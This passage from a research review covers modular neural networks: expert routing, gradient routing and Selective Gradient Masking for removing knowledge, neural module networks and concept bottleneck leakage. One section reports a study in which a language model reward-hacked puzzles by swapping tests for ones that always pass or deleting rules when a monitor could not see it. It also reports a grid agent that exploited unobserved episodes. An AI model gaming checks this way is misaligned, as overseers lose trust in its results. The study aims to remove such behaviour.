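The third network's value is a little under half of 1.39 nats, the maximum for four equally used modules. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. A conventional trained router did about as well with four modules, but with 16 modules its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for competition by energy.

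### High mutual information without much selectivity

Rossigneux and Haroun also ran an ablation test, which mutual information can't replace. They assigned each class to the module that won most of its images, ablated one module at a time, and compared the fall in accuracy on that module's classes with the fall on all other classes. These networks had four modules in both fc2 and the next layer, fc3. The figures are in percentage points.

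| Training | Layer | Fall on own classes | Fall on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | fc2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clusterability loss | fc2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | fc2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | fc3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clusterability loss | fc3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | fc3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

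The ordinary network has a gap even though its modules are arbitrary blocks, because each class is assigned to the block that responds to it most, and removing the most active block usually does the most damage. Another network's gap is therefore meaningful only when compared with the ordinary network's.

Competition raised the mutual information in fc2 about eighteenfold in the main experiment, but the gap in the ablation test is only 0.41 points larger than the ordinary network's. The gap is clearly larger only in fc3. In a run with the same settings, mutual information was 0.615 in fc2 and 0.307 in fc3, so fc2 had twice as much mutual information as fc3 but gained almost nothing in the ablation test.

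The routing loss trains the network to have a clear winning module for each input, whatever that module computes, so one module may respond slightly more strongly to dogs and another to vehicles even if they contain nearly the same features. Mutual information would not reveal this overlap.

The clusterability loss shows the opposite pattern, with very little mutual information but the largest gap in fc2. It divided the classes unevenly. In fc2, one module had 69 of the 100 classes and another had three, while in fc3 a single module had 86. Even so, the gap in fc2 casts some doubt on Rossigneux and Haroun's conclusion that this loss gives modules no meaningful roles.

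The gap may also make competition look worse than it is. In fc2, ablating a module did 2.0 times as much damage to its own classes as to others, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network. But a typical class still lost about 11 points each time one of the three other modules was ablated. Those losses add up to 34 points, more than the 22 it lost when its own module was ablated. The test also used only one trained network per method, and the paper doesn't explain whether another module takes over when the usual winner is missing. Rossigneux and Haroun also obtained high mutual information in two larger networks, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, but they report no ablations for either.

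### Modules trained together and used alone

In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the routing loss but left all modules active during training. The modules still came to prefer different classes. When the researchers used only the winning module for each image, accuracy fell because no module had learned to answer adequately alone. Jacobs and colleagues designed their competitive loss to avoid this kind of dependence between experts.

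A network trained with only some of its modules active can also lose accuracy when all of them are turned on. One trained with a single active module in fc2 classified 58.1% of images correctly that way and 53.5% with all its modules on. With routing in both fc2 and fc3, turning on all the modules reduced accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%. Similarly, the EMO model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored lower when given all 128. Training with random pool sizes fixed this by making the experts work in groups of many sizes. A designer who expects to remove modules later should probably vary which ones are present during training.

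### Experts small enough to read

If experts cover many unrelated topics because there are too few of them, one remedy is to add many more. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and each of the 512 × 512 pairs counts as an expert. Two losses, much like the balance and sharpness terms, push the router to use the parts evenly and to choose confidently for each token.

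The better of Monet's two versions scored slightly below ordinary Llama-style models of about the same size. At around four billion parameters, it averaged 51.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the Llama-style model.

Park and colleagues tested the experts by deleting them. They assigned an expert to one of 14 subjects if the router chose it at least twice as readily for that subject as for any other. Deleting a subject's experts lowered accuracy on its MMLU questions by 0.4 to 5.5 points (2.7 on average) and usually had a smaller effect on other subjects. Before the deletions, the model of this size scored only about ten points above guessing on MMLU, so the deletions removed perhaps a quarter of that margin.

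A version trained on code gave much stronger results, measured by the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts deleted | Fall on that language | Average fall on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.6 | 1.1 |
| C++ | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| Java | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Lua | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| PHP | 26.6 | 1.1 |

These are clear double dissociations, but programming languages may be unusually easy to separate because each has its own keywords and punctuation. Salomone and colleagues suggested the same explanation for the Arabic experts in Command A+.

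Park and colleagues also deleted the experts that the model used more on more toxic text. Removing 4.1% of experts cut the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark performance. Removing 14.4% cut it to 56% and lowered the benchmark average by about one point.

The comparisons with other models are weaker. No OLMoE expert met the rule for belonging to a subject, so the researchers deleted the most active expert for each subject instead. In the Llama-style model, they removed about 6% of neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. Larger deletions tend to reduce performance on other subjects more, so these results don't establish how much of Monet's advantage comes from its design.

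Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, later tested Monet by training small models on written records of chess games, where the true position of every piece is known. They scored the models on coverage, which measures how well the best single unit detects each property of the board, and reconstruction, which measures how well the units recover the whole board. They also tested their own design, MoE-X, which makes two changes to an ordinary mixture of experts. Its experts use ReLU, so most of their neurons are at zero for any given input, and its router selects the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons.

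| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar to GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet did worse than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't act independently because they share parts, but they didn't test this. Their result is consistent with the deletion results, since a set of experts can matter mainly for Python even if no single unit in it has a clear meaning.

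MoE-X did best, but the ordinary mixture of experts had nearly as large an advantage in coverage. This agrees with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in ordinary experts often match single concepts. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, and the new router added only 0.011. On ordinary text, a small MoE-X was about as easy to interpret as GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and a larger one was easier. All these scores are for neurons, and Yang and colleagues didn't ablate whole experts, so MoE-X may have readable neurons inside experts that have no clear role.

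Very small experts may also be less simple than they look. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a design that builds on Monet, describes pools of experts for code, biomedical text and academic citations that formed without labels. Its author cautions that the individual experts have not yet been shown to have single meanings or to explain the model's behaviour. A commenter adds that experts can encode a third meaning together. For example, one expert could mean "dog" when active alone, another "cat", and the two together "bird". The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate rates predict. However, two experts with one meaning each would also show this pattern if their topics often occur in the same text.

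## Assigning kinds of training data to chosen parameters

EMO forms groups of experts without labels, but nobody can tell before training which group will specialize in health and which in politics. To put a particular subject in known weights, usually so that it can be deleted later, a designer has to label some of the training data and control which weights that data can change.

### Gradient routing

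Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, get this control by editing gradients during training. Suppose a designer wants 64 chosen neurons to hold what a language model learns about viruses. Training then goes as follows:

1. The whole network, including the 64 neurons, processes every example as usual and predicts the next token.
2. The training program computes the loss and works backwards through the network to get the gradients. If the example carries the label "viruses", a mask blocks the gradients everywhere except in the 64 neurons.
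3. The optimiser updates the weights with whatever gradients are left.
4. After training, someone deletes the 64 neurons or sets them to zero.

In its simplest form, the mask adds one factor to the ordinary training step:

Δw = −η m ∂E/∂w

Here m is 1 for weights in the assigned part and 0 for all others. Suppose η is 0.1, and an example about viruses gives a gradient of 0.5 for an assigned weight and −0.8 for a weight elsewhere. Ordinary training would change them by −0.05 and +0.08. With the mask, the assigned weight still changes by −0.05, but the other weight does not change. On unlabelled text m is 1 everywhere, so the assigned neurons learn from that text too.

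Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalised large values in it. Then they trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

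Leaving digits out of the training data would not have given such a clean split. When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on only one of the two sets, its code also worked well for the other set.

### Absorption

The case for routing depends on the labels being incomplete, because if all the text about viruses were labelled, it would be simpler to delete it before training. If a filter misses a tenth of the relevant text, the model learns from that tenth and may store the result anywhere. Cloud and colleagues found that when they routed the labelled text to chosen parameters, what the model learned from related, unlabelled text often ended up there too, an effect they call absorption.

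Their explanation is that the assigned neurons take part in every forward pass. Once labelled examples have made those neurons useful for predicting text about viruses, they also help predict an unlabelled article on the same subject. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less from the article.

In a language model, the gradient on the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Suppose the correct token is "virus". If the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the gradient is −0.95. If the assigned neurons have already raised the probability to 0.60, the gradient is only −0.40, and every weight in the network gets a weaker training signal from that token. Nowlan and Hinton described a similar process in competing experts, where one expert's small early lead grows.

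The best evidence for this account is a comparison with DEMix, a design in which each domain has its own expert and only that expert processes the domain's text. Cloud and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what the models had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of those stories had labels, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories by more than filtering did, while removing the DEMix forest expert lowered it. The forest expert couldn't absorb anything from the unlabelled stories because it was switched off for them. It had learned only from the labelled stories, and the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from everything else.

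Absorption also seems to work when the labels are very narrow. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens whose output vectors lined up best with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, and adding a number to the dimension made the model write about California. But words with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so some of this would probably have happened without absorption.

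The results of a larger test are harder to interpret. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general educational text, so deletion alone did not selectively impair the model on hazardous biology. A selective effect appeared only after the researchers retrained the model for 32 steps on general text and then briefly on two of the hazardous texts. Its loss was then still 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above on general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, which suggests that the neurons had learned more than those words.

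Performance on general text probably fell because that text had also trained the 80 neurons. Gradient routing stops the labelled data from updating the rest of the network, but it doesn't stop other data from updating the assigned part. The rest of the network also never has to work without that part until someone deletes it.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems using a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It assigns some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer to the target subject and treats three kinds of data differently.

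| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network | Assigned part only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |
| Labelled as something else | Assigned part set to zero | All except the assigned part |

In the last row, the rest of the network trains without the assigned part. Examples whose kind is uncertain go in the middle row, where absorption can sort them.

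SGTM also applies the mask at a different point. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at a neuron's output, which has two side effects. Earlier layers lose the gradient that would have reached them through that neuron, and the weights leading out of the neuron are still updated, because their gradients don't pass through the block. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then zeroes those of the weights outside the assigned part.

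In the main controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. In each layer, they assigned one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons to Spanish. A quarter of the English text had a firm label and the rest was unlabelled. They then hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish text.

Filtering got worse quickly as the share of unlabelled Spanish grew, because the model learned from every Spanish story the filter missed. SGTM got worse much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model after deletion was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. But its loss on English was slightly higher than the filtered model's, about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. SGTM beat the earlier form of gradient routing on both languages.

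### How much leaks out

Leakage is a problem for named units too, but for SGTM it has an exact definition. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus various amounts of Spanish to get a curve relating Spanish loss to the number of Spanish tokens. They then used the curve to find how many Spanish tokens would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss as an SGTM model after deletion. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model was trained on.

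With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.7%. Filtering would have a leakage of 100% by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

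Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the assigned part stayed at one head and 64 neurons per layer and so became a smaller share of the network. Shilov and colleagues take this as a good sign for large models, and it is, but a weaker one than it looks. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the trend may come from the data as much as from the size. Leakage is also a ratio, so it can fall while the absolute amount that leaks stays the same.

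The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign implausibly low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other results by training a small adjustment to the output scores, but not here, to keep the comparison between sizes simple.

To check the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues also took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels and measured how strongly new text would change each part if no mask were applied. Spanish text mostly changed the assigned part and English text mostly changed the rest, consistent with absorption. However, the unassigned weights received updates of similar size from both languages, and they suspect that the direction of those updates matters as well as their size. The test also does not cover the harder case, in which the labels are poor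 from the start and the assigned part has to form anyway.

Spanish is easy to isolate because it has its own vocabulary, like Arabic in Command A+, and because writing English hardly depends on it.

### When other subjects need the same knowledge

Biology is a more realistic target because medicine and chemistry depend on it. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. In each layer, they assigned one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons to biology. They gave a firm "not biology" label to a random 10% of the other text and left the rest unlabelled.

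To make the losses comparable, they converted them into compute. They fitted a curve to ordinary models of four sizes,

ℓ = α C^(−β)

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would get there with 62% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
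|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gain on general knowledge because the freed compute is used to train them on more general text. SGTM's compute overhead is 5% in this calculation, and Shilov and colleagues report 6% elsewhere. The result was similar when they targeted military topics instead of biology. The SGTM model also relearned slowly, needing 350 steps of training on biology to recover, as many as the strictly filtered model.

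The middle column shows how removing biology affects subjects that share knowledge with it. Filtering out the biology articles carries a 7% penalty on these related subjects, because those articles help with medicine. The penalty with SGTM is 38%. Absorption probably explains much of the difference. An unlabelled article on infections contains a good deal of biology, so the biology neurons help to predict it, the rest of the network learns less from it, and deleting those neurons then removes some medicine too. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but it doesn't separate biology that someone forgot to label from biology that a doctor needs. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and they hope only for a better trade-off.

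Whether SGTM offers a better trade depends on the alternative. Compared with filtering out all the related subjects, SGTM preserves much more knowledge of medicine and removes more knowledge of biology. Filtering out only the biology articles loses far less other knowledge than SGTM does, and it already imposes a 95% penalty on biology.

The assigned part was also a poor biology module. The penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion. Labelled articles could train only 64 neurons and one head per layer, apparently too few to learn the subject. The model had never learned most of the biology, so the deletion removed less than a reader might infer from the 99%.

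This matters little if the goal is a model without biology knowledge, but it matters a lot if the designer wants one model that serves vetted biologists with the module on and everyone else with it off. For the second purpose, Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 assigned neurons per layer, in which biology text could also train the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) and the weights leading out of the MLP neurons.

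| Version | Biology penalty before deletion | Biology penalty after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85% | 99% |
| Loose | 30% | 88% |

The loose version is much closer to a working module. With the part on, the model has a fair amount of biology knowledge, and deleting the part removes most of it. But more of that knowledge remains after deletion, and even with the part on, the model has much less of it than an ordinary model. On the other subjects, the model lost almost nothing before deletion, with a penalty of 3% on related subjects and a gain of 1% on general knowledge.

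*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes a design for the same use. Each layer has a large core MLP for general knowledge and a smaller auxiliary MLP for each restricted subject, and the labels on the data determine which of these MLPs are trained. After training, an operator can switch on the core with any combination of permitted auxiliary modules. The core has to be trained to work with these combinations, but the paper warns that switching on auxiliary modules at random too often during training makes the core itself worse.

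### Routing unwanted behaviour in larger models

Labels can mark behaviour as well as subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to reach diamond squares rather than ghost squares on a grid, but the trainers could only sometimes see which kind it had reached. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see and to head for nearby ghosts when they couldn't. Routing directed what the agent learned from labelled episodes into either a diamond expert or a ghost expert. With only the diamond expert in use and 5% of squares labelled, the agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many labels.

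The largest tests so far apply this idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting one of the rules, or by solving an easier puzzle. The experiment's monitor could detect only the replaced test.

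Penalizing the model each time the monitor caught it ended that trick, but the model then deleted a rule in about 26% of its attempts. Ward and colleagues instead froze the original model and added two sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to discard. Attempts the monitor flagged could change only the neurons to discard, while all other attempts could change both sets. They also trained the model without the neurons to discard on a separate programming task where these tricks were impossible, much as SGTM's last kind of data trains the network to work without the assigned part.

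During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed the neurons meant to be discarded, it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model. A comparison model had the same two sets of neurons and the same deletion, but no routing. It solved as many puzzles as the routed model but still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so deleting some of the new neurons was not enough to prevent cheating.

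This experiment is weaker evidence about absorption than it seems. The undetectable tricks never became common during training, presumably because the model was still getting its full reward from the detectable one, so the assigned neurons had little to absorb. Ward and colleagues saw undetected tricks disappear in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, but in those tasks they also punished flagged cheating when the model ran without the neurons that were to be discarded.

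They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of a stronger model's programming work, some of which contained cheating. After the deletion, the model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered records. The two models have roughly 30 and 125 times as many parameters as Shilov and colleagues' largest. But because the original weights stayed frozen, the tests show that routing can contain what a model learns late in training, not that it can divide the knowledge of a large model trained from scratch.

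### Experts that start with a labelled role

A router, like a mask, can connect labels to weights. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes fixed routing, where people decide which module handles which input, from learned routing, where the router learns this during training. Fixed routing guarantees that each module handles its assigned kind of input, but it needs a label for every input, including those that users type in after training. A compromise is to fix the routing briefly at the start of training and then let the router learn it.

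AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried this with four experts named after networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They took a trained language model and made four copies of each layer, including its attention, so the experts started out identical. Each token goes through one expert per layer.

For the first stage they collected 3,055 worked answers to problems in mathematics, social reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4o labelled each sentence with one of the four roles, and the sentence's tokens trained only the expert for that role. In the second stage they froze the experts and trained just the routers on the same answers. In the third they removed all the restrictions and trained the whole model on 939,000 examples of instructions and answers, about 300 times as many as in the first stage.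 The loss measured only how well the model predicted the next token.

The experts kept their roles during the third stage, with the version based on Llama-3.2-1B still sending test prompts to the same experts throughout. These prompts were easy cases, because AlKhamissi and colleagues had a language model write them to suit each expert. The stability may come from the process that Nowlan and Hinton described, here working in the designer's favour. Training included no load-balancing loss, so nothing pushed the router to spread mathematics over all four experts.

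AlKhamissi and colleagues also ablated the experts at the end of training and found evidence that they have different functions, which stable routing alone would not show. Removing the logic expert steeply reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly increased it. Removing the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything, so that expert is closer to a shared component than to a module with one role.

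The results were mixed on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some groups of subtasks depended mainly on the matching expert, while others depended on several experts. The groups are rough. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o sorted the subtasks into the four roles and put film recommendations and a puzzle about who is lying in the social group.

Tests borrowed from neuroscience, which look for the units that respond most to a given kind of material, also gave partial support. The test for difficult reasoning identified the logic expert. The language test identified the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other people did not clearly identify the social expert, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples.

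The experts did not keep their intended roles in every design. When they shared their attention and differed only in their MLPs, as in most mixture-of-experts models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model still specialised as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter one and a different model with 1.7 billion parameters did not. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't explain why. Since most large models use the shared design and the failures came at the larger sizes, the success of the version with separate attention is weak evidence about how a model of current size would behave. They did not test either version above 3 billion parameters.

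The effect on accuracy depends on the comparison. In the table, "unseeded" is a model with the same four experts per layer and the same training data but no assigned roles, and "dense" is an ordinary model without experts. MATH, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, dense | 36.8% | 4.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 1B, unseeded | 30.5% | 3.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
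| Llama 1B, seeded | 34.7% | 4.6% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3B, dense | 58.0% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3B, unseeded | 51.6% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3B, seeded | 57.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

Among models with experts, assigning roles helped more often than it hurt. The dense model, which stores far fewer weights, still outscored the seeded one on three of the four tests at the smaller size and on all four at the larger. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report higher scores after removing the least useful expert. For MMLU and BBH, though, they picked the best result from several possible removals, which would raise almost any model's score.

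The logic expert has a clear role, but the other three experts may also contribute to mathematics. Every expert began as a full copy of the trained layer, so those three probably still hold some of the original model's knowledge. Someone who deleted the logic expert to remove an ability would have to check how fast the others could recover it.

### Experts trained apart and merged

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) and FlexOlmo keep the domains apart for longer by training the experts as separate models. BTX makes several copies of one language model, trains each on its own domain, such as code or mathematics, and then combines the copies' MLPs as experts in a single model. It averages the remaining weights and trains the merged model on mixed data so that a router can learn to choose between the experts. FlexOlmo is meant for organisations that don't want to share their data. Each organisation trains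 an expert alongside a frozen public model, which helps the experts work together later without joint training. An organisation can also withdraw its expert afterwards.

Information cannot leak between experts during the separate training, because no expert is trained on another's data. BTX's final stage ends this separation, since the router can then send any token to any expert. FlexOlmo skips that stage, so an organisation that withdraws its expert also withdraws whatever the model learned from its data, except what the public text already contained.

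The drawback is that someone has to choose the domains in advance and sort the data into them. An expert for medicine and another for biology would each have to learn about cells, because neither can use what the other learns during training. The DEMix result also applies here. If biology text turns up in the public data or in another organisation's collection, a separately trained biology expert cannot absorb it, and deleting that expert leaves the knowledge in the parameters trained on that text.

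## Giving units named meanings

Routing determines which weights learn from a kind of data, but not what those weights should compute. Some designers also specify what a unit's output should mean, such as where the dogs are in a picture or whether a bird has brown wings. If the unit keeps that meaning, nobody has to work out its role after training, and a person can check or correct its output.

### Modules called "find" and "filter"

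A neural module network answers a question by running a small program. The program for counting the black dogs in a picture is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). Each of the three operations is a module, usually a small network with its own weights. "Find" should pick out all the dogs, "filter" should keep only the black ones, and "count" should return the number left.

The basic design trains the modules only on the final answer. If "find" picks out just the black dogs and "filter" passes them on unchanged, the count of black dogs is still right, so the loss corrects neither module. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes the same problem for modules such as "relocate", which moves from one object to another. For "red objects left of the cube", "relocate" should find everything to the left of the cube, whatever its colour. But it also receives a weighted mixture of the question's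 words, and if the mixture includes "red", the module can learn to look for red things as well.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured how well modules did their named jobs. One of the networks judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. Other software first drew boxes around the objects, and each module then gave every box a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have chosen. The researchers calculated an F1 score by comparing these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above 0.5. They supplied the correct program each time, so program errors could not lower the scores. Because the software's boxes were imperfect, even perfect modules could have scored at most 0.89.

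The first version answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, "find" gave most of the boxes meaningless probabilities, yet "count" still produced the right number. This version of "count" received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could find the objects itself.

Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler versions of "count". One adds up the boxes' probabilities. It has no weights, so it can't learn another module's task, but it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The other has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to ignore improbable and overlapping boxes without access to the image.

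They also hid words that the other modules weren't supposed to use, because a language model's representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour. Before this change, "find[llamas]" missed every llama in one picture, probably because it was looking only for llamas that were eating. Finally, they pretrained "find" and "filter" on another dataset with labelled boxes.

| Version | Correct answers | Modules' F1 |
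|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small "count", other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small "count", pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small "count" with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The last version lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and its modules still scored only about half of the maximum. In an average example, more than half of the boxes they selected were wrong. "Find" improved from 0.12 to 0.52, but "relocate", which had no pretraining, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. "Find" also scored much higher on common objects (0.71 for dogs) than on rare ones (0.05 for safety pins).

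In a second network, which answered questions about written passages, supervising the modules did not make the answers worse. Each module's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct words, added up over the correct phrases, so lower is better. A module that puts half its probability on a single correct phrase scores 0.69, and one that puts 1% there scores 4.6. Rough, automatically generated targets for the modules that find numbers and dates improved the average module score from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The general "find" module also improved, although it had no targets of its own.

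Which modules were included also affected what each one did. Without a module for picking the largest number, "find[touchdown]" has to find the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the average from 6.5 to 8.4. Adding a module that could read an answer straight from the passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the other modules' score from 6.9 to 9.5, partly because they got less training.

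A module that does its named job should work in new programs, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Subramanian and colleagues trained the text network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. But in the picture network, the version with the least faithful modules tended to do best on new kinds of program. Berlot-Attwell describes another module network that failed on new combinations even with the correct programs, so its modules had probably learned to work only in familiar arrangements.

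The surest way to preserve a module's role is to write its operation by hand instead of training it. In one network that Berlot-Attwell reviews, the "and" module outputs the smaller of two probabilities, so training can't change what it does. This method doesn't work for "find", because nobody can write that operation by hand.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses labels to fix the meaning of individual units. An encoder turns the input into a score for each predefined concept, and a label predictor predicts the answer from those scores alone. On CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, the concepts include wing colour and beak shape, and the answer is one of 200 species. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that score (an intervention), and the model will revise its answer.

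The label predictor receives the exact concept score, even though people read it as a yes or a no. Suppose two equally common species both have brown wings, and the encoder scores "brown wings" at 0.70 for every bird of the first species and 0.71 for every bird of the second. A user would read both scores as a yes, but the label predictor can identify the species perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.705. If the user changes the score to 1, its true value, the label predictor does no better than chance at telling the two species apart.

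This is leakage into a unit, because the score contains information that its named meaning doesn't cover. Let C be the true value of the concept, Ĉ the score and Y the label. There are two kinds:

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The score has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has. In the example, the true wing colour gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit.
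- **Leakage between concepts:** I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for one concept reveals more about another than the true value does, as when the score for brown wings also indicates the length of the beak.

### How training affects leakage

Designers can train the two parts of the model in three ways.

| Training | The encoder learns from | The label predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concepts |
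| Sequential | Concept labels | The finished encoder's scores |
| Joint | Concept labels and the final answer | The encoder's scores as they change |

Joint training minimises λ × (concept loss) + (task loss), where λ sets the weight of the concept labels. The task loss changes the encoder directly, so it rewards any extra information in the scores that improves the answer. Sequential training removes that reward, but the label predictor can still use any extra information the scores happen to contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found similar leakage in both methods.

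A hard concept model uses independent training and rounds each score to 0 or 1, so 0.70 and 0.71 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition, and measured close to zero leakage in them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which hard concepts still leaked a little. The definition of task leakage allows for this. If the encoder misses brown wings mostly in one species, its mistakes, even after rounding, give information about the species that the true wing colour doesn't.

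Parisini and colleagues measured task leakage as

[I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label and negative results count as zero. The wing example scores 1, the maximum. They used a similar formula for pairs of concepts.

They also showed that concept accuracy, the usual check, can miss leakage. Two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes got every concept and every label right. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model still got every label right, but the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had a λ of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the first, and more leakage of both kinds.

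Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage was also higher when the scores could be any number rather than a probability, which left more room for extra information. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. For example, the right cancer treatment may depend on whether the tumour has spread, which isn't among the concepts that doctors label in a local biopsy. If the model can detect signs of spread in the image, joint training rewards it for encoding this information in another score, such as tumour grade. Correcting the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

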